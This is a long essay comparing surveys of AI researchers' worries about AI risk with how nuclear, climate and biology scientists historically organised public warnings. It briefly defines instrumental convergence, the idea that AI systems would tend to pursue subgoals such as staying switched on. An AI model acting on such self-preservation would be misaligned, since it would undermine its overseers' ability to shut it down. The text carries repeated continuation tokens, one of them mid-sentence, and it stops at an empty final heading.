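A researcher could honestly give very different answers to UCL and AI Impacts without changing her mind. For example, a university researcher who works on image recognition may have seen fake videos of politicians and be nearly certain that there will be far more of them at the next election. She may also think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI eventually ends in disaster for humanity, though she has only a vague idea of how. She would write "misinformation" when UCL asks for the one thing that worries her most, and "10 per cent" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of disaster.

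UCL asked what worries her, and people tend to worry about things that are near, likely and easy to picture. That may be why she worries more about a dishonest election than about a one in ten chance of losing everything, even though the latter seems much worse.

Many real respondents seem to think the way she does. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 per cent said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 10 per cent. In the 2023 edition, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

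A sceptic could reply that a respondent who answered 10 per cent would never have thought of that figure if nobody had asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its question. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the group focuses on existential risk, and that treating researchers as forecasters hides how unsure and varied their views are. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

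I don't think the sceptic's objection can be dismissed, because people will give a number for almost anything if a survey asks for one. But UCL's question can understate concern, because it allows only one answer, and a danger that every researcher ranked second would get zero per cent. Neither figure measures how many researchers are worried, since the 3.4 per cent are people who put existential risk first and the 51 per cent are people who, once asked, consider it fairly likely.

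A third survey suggests that mixed feelings are common. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group those who gave similar answers. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were simply positive.

### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

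People who warn about AI often suspect that their colleagues would agree with them if they had read more about safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 people, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with nearly any goal. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

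People who were more familiar with the research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

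His data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Doubt could also be the cause of unfamiliarity, because people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. About 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. They know the vocabulary and are worried, so their answers alone could produce part of the correlation.

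He also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence on this point. He randomly gave each person one of four short readings, three of which were warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Opinions barely moved in any group. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have had some visible effect, although five minutes of reading is a weak treatment and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

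The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could also argue that worry comes from not knowing enough engineering. I wouldn't draw that conclusion, and the evidence that scepticism comes from not knowing enough about safety isn't much stronger.

Perhaps more usefully, Field found that experts' beliefs cluster, with some thinking of AI as a tool that people control and others as an agent that might escape control. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

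### Normal technology and the certainty trough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the tool view its best-known form in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world gradually, as people and institutions work out how to use it, and that people can stay in control of it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. On this view, the main dangers come from how people deploy AI, and talk of imminent superintelligence is a distraction.

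O'Donovan and colleagues think their respondents mostly see AI this way, because the respondents worried much more about how AI is used than about machines escaping human control. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

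But in UCL's own survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of the distant future. Still, the result is surprising if the field regards AI as comparable to electricity. People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to write about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

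The researchers who warn in public seem much less typical of the field in their views on timing than in their views on danger. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median respondent expected a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio also cites a panel of experts whose median member expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading labs do. So more of the field probably agrees that superintelligence would be dangerous than that it is three years away.

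Perhaps the field is wrong about timing because most of it works too far from the newest systems, or perhaps the people in the labs are too close to them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the *certainty trough* is relevant here. In his research on nuclear missiles, the people who built guidance systems knew all the ways their measurements could fail. Officials who relied on the missiles but didn't build them were much more confident. People further away, such as critics and advocates of rival weapons, were doubtful again. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the technology, it starts high, dips, and rises again, and the dip is the trough.

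O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI fits this pattern and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. I don't think their survey shows this. It shows that researchers worry about many different things, but a group can have varied opinions even if each member is completely certain. To support their conclusion, they would need to measure how certain each person is and compare that with how closely that person works on AI systems.

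It's also unclear who is closest. Seventy-seven per cent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and one of them complained that the "leading edge of research is not in universities". If the engineers at frontier labs are the closest, the professors may be the overconfident people in the trough. A retired pioneer or a chief executive might be in the trough too. The theory also concerns confidence rather than fear. Someone who is really unsure whether AI will be catastrophic shouldn't put the chance at 0 or 99 per cent, and might well say 10.

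### Who answered, and when

UCL reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses it analysed amount to only 4.3 per cent of the invitations. AI Impacts got answers from about 10 per cent of the addresses it wrote to, and analysed answers from 8 per cent. When rates are this low, a small difference in who replies can change the results a lot, though low rates alone don't prove the results wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of all researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If 12 per cent of them replied, and only 8 per cent of everyone else did, the survey would put that share at 50 per cent.

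Nobody knows which way the errors go. Worried people may be more likely to answer questions about extinction, and people interested in the social effects of technology may be more likely to answer UCL's. Both surveys probably also include too few people from frontier labs. AI Impacts, which finds names through conferences where those labs publish less and less, acknowledges this. Karanam found the same share of existential worry in industry as in universities, but "industry" includes every firm that uses AI, such as banks, so the finding is weak evidence of opinion inside OpenAI.

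Wording matters at least as much as who replies. AI Impacts got a median date of 2042 when it asked when machines could do every human task, and 2098 when it asked about every human occupation. If such a small change can shift an answer by 56 years, the 10 per cent figure for catastrophe is surely sensitive to wording too. The meaning of "catastrophe" can also vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Its definition of catastrophic includes a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

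The survey data are also dated. UCL's respondents answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply, and AI Impacts' respondents answered more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had already doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024. This probably exaggerates the change in opinion, since people favour round numbers and a median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their answers.

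In December 2024, most AI researchers did not favour slowing down. When AI Impacts asked them what global speed of AI development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. At that time, most of the field agreed with researchers who asked for more safety research, but not with those who asked for a pause.

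That may have changed since. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but most still saw the biggest dangers in how people might use AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, possibly the same one, favour either slowing or stopping frontier development. With only 103 people in the Cybernews poll, though, chance alone could move a result by about nine points either way, more than the gap between 34 and 40 per cent.

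## How did nuclear scientists organise their warnings?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed thousands of scientists. Some expected a nuclear arms race well before the public knew that a bomb existed, but secrecy rules allowed them to warn only officials. After the war they set up organisations to warn the public. Over the next forty years, physicists tried most of the ways of organising warnings that AI researchers have used since 2015, and a few that AI researchers haven't used.

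### Warnings inside the Manhattan Project

In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to explain the structure of the atom, met Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and urged them to talk to the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before an arms race began. He persuaded neither of them, although he had as much prestige as any living physicist. Churchill thought that Bohr "ought to be confined" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). Albert Einstein then suggested contacting leading scientists in other countries directly, according to Byers (2002) in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, but Bohr wouldn't break the security rules.

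Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He had joined to make sure that Hitler wouldn't be the only one with such a weapon. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he resigned and asked to go home. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He was to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

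Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure couldn't serve as a warning because nobody outside knew the reason for it, whereas Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was front-page news. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote about why others had stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about the work and were happy to let someone else decide how to use it.

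By 1945, the project's Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main technical problems, and people there had time to think about what would happen next. A committee of seven met there under James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate. Its members included Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted their report. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on national policy and wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware.

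The Franck Report argued that America couldn't keep the basic physics secret for more than a few years or corner the world's uranium. A bigger stockpile wouldn't protect it either, because an enemy that feared being outgunned might strike first and destroy its cities. The report concluded that only international agreement could really protect America, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. It therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. For readers who thought agreement was hopeless, it added that an arms race would start in earnest the morning after the first explosion, so America should want to delay that explosion while it increased its lead.

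Franck and his colleagues guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They were also certain that Americans, once they understood the weapon, would support every attempt to make its use impossible, but in August 1945 Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings.

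Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, with a covering memo that seems to Byers to have been meant to weaken its effect. Four days later a panel of four eminent physicists, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Stimson, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Stimson's main advisory committee had already agreed on 1 June, before the report was finished, to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

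Szilard then tried a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs for the rest of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed. To attract more support, he accepted in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that America might have to use the bomb if it published its surrender terms in detail and Japan refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this much weaker version, only eleven more than had signed the first.

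Szilard also sent copies of his petition to other laboratories. Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, received one at Los Alamos but declined to circulate it. He replied that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists no special say in its use, though he later claimed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping. The petition travelled through Army channels, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reprints it as *Szilard Petition*. Two later government lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation.

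Meanwhile Compton had asked for a poll, which may be the earliest survey of researchers about the danger of their own work. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that 150 people read five options, which they could not keep a copy of, and voted by putting a number in an envelope. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Thirty-nine preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives watching. Twenty-three wanted whatever use would end the war soonest with the fewest American deaths, 16 wanted a public demonstration but no military use, and 3 wanted neither.

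The results of the vote seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them, as the bookseller J. F. Ptak remarked in a comment quoted by Gizmodo. Someone who favoured dropping the bomb could correctly say that 87 per cent had chosen an option that allowed it, while an opponent could correctly say that 83 per cent wanted a demonstration first. It also isn't clear what "military demonstration" meant, since a voter might have imagined an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base.

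### The lobby of 1945

After Hiroshima the scientists could talk about the bomb in public, and within two months they had a bill to oppose. The May-Johnson bill of 3 October 1945, which the War Department helped draft, would have created a commission with sweeping control over atomic energy. Military officers could have held its most powerful posts, and people who disclosed atomic information would have faced years in prison. Andrew May, the congressman in charge of it, scheduled one day of hearings.

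Scientists at the project's sites were in touch with one another, partly because the Army had brought them together. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) reports that by the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. These representatives lobbied for a while and then returned to their laboratories, so many people shared the campaigning. In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had a small office and one secretary.

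The nuclear scientists won the support of much larger groups, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and a large federation of trade unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative May gave way and held another day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the security rules to force a showdown.

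The scientists weren't unanimous. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. After amendments, McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission.

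Accounts differ on how much of this was the scientists' doing. The historian Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, called their movement "perhaps the only sustained organized political activity by scientists as such in world history". A legal scholar wrote in 1948 that they had become a major political factor in the legislation, but Briggle, in *Federation of American Scientists*, finds the federation's own effect hard to assess. The scientists had help from inside the government, where one of Truman's own aides, John Snyder, wrote a critique of the bill. McMahon was an ambitious new senator, and TIME credits a group of senators under Arthur Vandenberg with holding out for an all-civilian commission when the House wanted a soldier on it. The scientists' clearest achievement was to delay the first bill. The House was ready to pass it quickly, and their protests gave everyone else time to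 read it.

The scientists also lost some of what they had fought for. Congress tightened the secrecy provisions amid alarm over a spy case in early 1946. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, describes last-minute changes that introduced heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets. A committee of military officers got a formal role in advising the civilians.

The scientists' larger defeat was over international control of atomic energy. In *A peril and a hope*, the historian Alice Kimball Smith (1965) lists the movement's main arguments for it, which were that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused to accept it on American terms, and by the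 end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The scientists had helped to decide which Americans would control the bombs, but they had not prevented the arms race that the Franck committee had warned of.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*, but its influence soon faded. Briggle puts its annual budget in 1969 at about $7,000. In 1970 it hired Jeremy Stone as president, and for five years he was its entire staff. Membership grew by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974, mostly because of his monthly newsletter and his promotion of it. By the mid-1980s the federation relied more on journalists, policy analysts and professional staff than on famous scientists. Physicists had once done its lobbying alongside their research, and employing people to do this work seems to have saved the federation.

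### The Bulletin and its clock

In December 1945 Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago. Rabinowitch edited it for most of the next three decades. It gave physicists a place to debate policy in public. In 1946 it printed a version of the Franck Report, which until then had been secret and existed in only a handful of copies.

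The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband Alexander had signed Szilard's petition, to design its June 1947 cover. She drew a clock with midnight standing for nuclear catastrophe, and set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good. In 1949, after the Soviet test, the editor Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, and from then on the clock's setting served as a kind of forecast.

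The Doomsday Clock is probably the most famous warning any group of scientists has produced. It needs no translation, and newspapers report it whenever it moves. But a minute on the clock has no defined meaning, so no event could show that a setting was wrong. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the world may have been closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The Bulletin says that the clock follows long-term trends and that the crisis was over before anyone could have reset it. That's reasonable, but it makes the clock of little use for warning people about a danger that develops in days. Historians also don't commonly trace any treaty or law to the clock.

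### Oppenheimer, Teller and the price of advising

Oppenheimer preferred to influence policy from inside the government. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Truman overruled the committee three months later.

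Teller had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb inside the government for years. He expected the Soviet Union to build one whatever America did, and feared what would happen if it built one first. Oppenheimer's committee thought that America's existing bombs would be enough to deter an attack and that restraint might limit the destructiveness of war. The two men had access to much the same secrets. They disagreed partly about whether Teller's design would work, a question that a better design had settled by 1951. They disagreed mostly about how the Soviet leaders would behave, and neither man was an expert on that.

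By 1953 Oppenheimer was making his doubts public. In his article *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argued that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the enemy's two-thousandth. That December the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance. At a hearing the following spring, a three-member board examined his friendships with communists in the 1930s, a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would feel more secure if public matters were in hands other than Oppenheimer's.

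The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission confirmed this by four votes to one in June 1954, about a day before his contract as an adviser was due to end. He lost his clearance partly because of the false story, which was a real offence, but the board also held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. Other government advisers could conclude that unwelcome advice might be held against them too. Briggle thinks the judgement weakened scientists' political influence by damaging their image as trustworthy and independent. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer died.

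Teller also suffered. Many physicists refused to shake his hand for years afterwards, and he lost close friends. But he remained welcome in Washington, which is more useful to someone who wants to affect policy than being welcome among physicists.

### Eleven names and a private channel

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement on the danger and collected signatures by letter. Einstein signed about a week before he died. Russell presented the statement, which became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955 at an event chaired by Rotblat.

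The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had eleven signatories, ten of whom had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. Bertrand Russell wanted people from both sides of the Cold War, so he was pleased to get Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Like the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, it was signed by people who disagreed about many other issues, but it also called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

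Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. They came from ten countries, and three were from the Soviet Union. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born nearby, paid for the meeting. Rotblat ran the resulting Pugwash Conferences for the next sixteen years while working as a medical physicist. He had moved into this branch of nuclear physics after Los Alamos, sure that it would benefit people. He had also organised the Atom Train, an exhibition that toured Britain and explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. By his account, these activities led him to Russell. His career shows that a scientist can campaign without giving up research.

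Pugwash was a private channel between the Soviet and Western blocs. People attended as individuals, the sessions were closed, and nobody was supposed to attribute remarks to a speaker afterwards. Soviet scientists could go only with their government's permission, so Western critics suspected, sometimes rightly, that Moscow was using the meetings for propaganda. But those scientists could also take ideas back to the Kremlin, which American physicists had few other ways to reach.

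In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed automatic earthquake detectors, known as black boxes. The detectors looked like a compromise because the American government insisted on foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. Pugwash had put a technical proposal before both leaders within three months, which Bohr never managed. But the two governments failed to agree on how many inspections would still be necessary, and the proposal did not lead to a complete ban.

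### Pauling's petition and the test ban

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist, took the opposite approach and sought as many signatures as possible. In May 1957 he, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, posted copies from their home to scientists around the world. He gave the United Nations 9,235 signatures in January 1958, and the total later passed 11,000, from 49 countries. Because Pauling was asking scientists to sign, his list was much better evidence of expert concern than the number of signatures on the AI pause letter.

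The signers claimed that fallout from each test harmed people all over the world and would cause more children to be born with serious defects. In a televised debate with Pauling in February 1958, Teller replied that the danger from fallout was very small compared with ordinary risks. The two claims were partly compatible, because a small extra risk for each person can mean thousands of deaths when spread over billions of people. In 1958 nobody could measure the effects of such low doses well enough to settle the disagreement.

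Pauling's university, Caltech, pushed him out as head of its chemistry division that year. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of everyone who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, knowing he could go to prison for contempt, and the senators backed down.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. On the day it came into force, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that public protest deserves much of the credit for the treaty, because it made governments that wanted to keep testing feel they had to stop. He says scientists supplied the alarming facts, but most of the pressure came from mass organisations, marches and frightened parents.

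Other historians put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis, which scared Kennedy and Khrushchev into looking for something they could agree on. Kennedy also hoped to keep China and other countries from getting the bomb. Government science advisers mattered too, though there were far fewer of them than signers of Pauling's petition. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. A voluntary halt to testing began that autumn and lasted nearly three years.

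The timing is evidence against giving the petition most of the credit. Pauling's signatures had been at the United Nations for more than five years when the treaty was signed, while the missile crisis had happened less than ten months earlier. The treaty's terms are some evidence for Wittner's view, though. They banned the tests that produced the most fallout, which was what had upset the public, but allowed underground testing. The two superpowers exploded more bombs after 1963 than before, so the protesters got rid of most of the fallout but did not end the arms race. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, although Teller had urged it to reject even this limited ban.

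### Refusing the money

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating pledges not to seek or accept SDI research money. By May 1986 the organisers had counted about 6,500 signatures, roughly 3,700 from professors and senior researchers and the rest from graduate students and junior researchers. More than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments had signed.

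Scientists who signed this pledge gave up the chance of SDI money, whereas signing an open letter required no such sacrifice. Some gave up more than others, and a cosmologist who would never have applied for the money gave up nothing. The programme's officials answered that they had far more proposals than they could fund, which was probably true. Most of the money went to companies and government laboratories anyway, so mass refusal couldn't deprive the programme of researchers, but it did make it difficult to claim that the country's physicists believed in the missile shield.

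The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, also commissioned a study of the laser and particle-beam weapons that the shield might need. Its panel had access to classified information, and some of its members worked in weapons research. In 1987 the panel concluded that scientists would need at least ten more years of research just to find out whether such weapons could work. It didn't urge anyone to refuse funding or ask Congress to cut the budget. Congress repeatedly gave Reagan less than he asked for, but it had been doing that before either the pledge or the study appeared, and deficits were another reason to limit spending.

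Physicists had more success in Moscow. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel, 2021) describes how von Hippel, as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, worked with the physicists who advised Mikhail Gorbachev on ending nuclear tests. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. Disagreement over foreign monitoring on Soviet soil had been the main obstacle to a full test ban in 1963.

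Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues from Soviet sources that such contacts changed policy. Reformers in Moscow got arguments and technical proposals from their American colleagues, and because one man could decide Soviet policy, persuading him was enough. In the United States, scientists could easily reach Congress, the press and the White House, but so could Teller, who had encouraged Reagan to pursue missile defence.

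The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says the scientists' earliest efforts to influence the government failed, but that they later made a difference on test limits and restraint in missile defence. The association campaigns for arms control, so it has some interest in crediting them, but Evangelista's archival evidence also suggests they had influence. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that America limit SDI, its planned missile defence system, before he would sign a treaty on medium-range missiles. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. He also badly needed to spend less on weapons, and might have made the same concession without their advice. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December.

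## How did climate scientists and molecular biologists organise their warnings?

Most of the physicists' organisations assessed the nuclear danger and campaigned against it at the same time. Climate scientists have kept assessment and campaigning more separate. Since 1988 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the evidence under rules that forbid it to recommend a policy, and scientists who want to campaign do so separately, in their own names. Molecular biologists working towards something risky have twice, in 1974 and 2024, announced the danger themselves and stopped the work.

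### How the IPCC writes a report

Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Hundreds of scientists review published research for the panel and assess what it shows overall. The panel does no new research itself, as the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, explains. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it. The panel has published a full set of reports every five to nine years.

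Under the procedures in IPCC (2018), a report begins with a scoping meeting, which prepares an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau, a committee of scientists elected by the governments, chooses among them. According to Climate Access, the bureau can also pick experts whom nobody nominated, and all the authors are volunteers. The bureau tries to balance nationalities as well as disciplines, partly to help with later negotiations. An IPCC author writes in Anthropology News that these go more easily when the authors come from many countries, especially if they know policymakers at home. This author helped to write the first report for which developing countries supplied most of the scientists, over thirty years after the panel was founded.

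IPCC authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. Anyone with relevant expertise can apply to be a reviewer. The authors then revise the draft, add a short summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments at the same time. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have taken account of every comment, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 comments.

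In the last stage, authors and government delegates meet for about a week to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes final sessions that run through the night. Governments accept the long report as a whole without editing its chapters, and the authors can refuse any change to the summary that contradicts the chapters.

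In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a sentence attributing some of the warming to humans. After long argument, the delegates agreed on the wording "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income from the summary, but the data stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read.

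In return for these compromises, governments become partly responsible for the result. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes this as ownership of the content, though she also thinks the process looks less ideal when examined closely. A government that has agreed to each sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later as the work of activists. Katharine Mach and her colleagues compared successive drafts and found that governments' revisions generally made the summaries longer.

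IPCC reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so their authors write many conditional statements. In 2018 they reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. They didn't say whether anyone should make these cuts, or whose emissions should fall, so a government that wants to keep burning coal can still accept the finding. The rule doesn't make the reports completely neutral, because publishing a report about 1.5°C draws attention to that target, but governments had asked for the report. The International AI Safety Report also avoids recommending policies, but governments don't have to approve its wording.

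### Testimony, petitions and arrests

On 23 June 1988, a few months before the IPCC first met, James Hansen, the head of a NASA climate laboratory in New York, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. He was 99 per cent confident that the warming was not due to chance, and he had a "high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was causing it. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. Many of his colleagues also expected the world to warm, but thought he claimed more certainty than the data supported. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC judged that scientists probably wouldn't detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for another decade or more.

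Hansen was right that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and he said so seven years before the governments in Madrid agreed to a weaker claim. His forecasts were less accurate, since the scenario he thought most plausible projected more warming than has occurred. A lone expert can speak much sooner than a committee, but the public has no good way to tell which ones are right.

For the next two decades he mostly carried on with research. From 2009 he also took part in protests, and police arrested him at a coal site in West Virginia and several times outside the White House. He retired from NASA in 2013, at 72, to spend more time campaigning. Like Geoffrey Hinton, he left at an age when he had little to lose by leaving, but he had given his main warning twenty-five years earlier, while still in the job, which Hinton had not.

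Other climate campaigners collected signatures. In 1992 about 1,700 scientists signed a "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity" from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American pressure group. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, revived it as a series of papers in the journal BioScience. More than 15,000 scientists signed the 2017 paper, and more than 11,000 signed one in 2019 that declared a climate emergency. The 2019 paper also recommended that people eat mostly plants, that economies stop pursuing growth in GDP, and that the world stabilise its population. The organisers had to remove some invented names, including Mickey Mouse, and many of the signatories didn't study the climate.

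Two doctoral students in Scotland founded Scientist Rebellion in 2020 for scientists willing to break the law. In August 2021 the group leaked a draft of an IPCC summary because its members feared that governments would weaken it. The final version, published in April 2022, kept the draft's most quoted finding, that global emissions would have to peak before 2025 to hold warming to 1.5°C. That month Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, chained himself to the door of a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles, and police arrested him. He kept his job, but Rose Abramoff, an earth scientist, lost hers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory after the two unfurled a banner at a scientific conference in December 2022.

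The leak shows that the separation between assessing and campaigning depends on trust. Some campaigners no longer believed the approved summary would be honest, so they bypassed the approval process.

### Erring on the side of least drama

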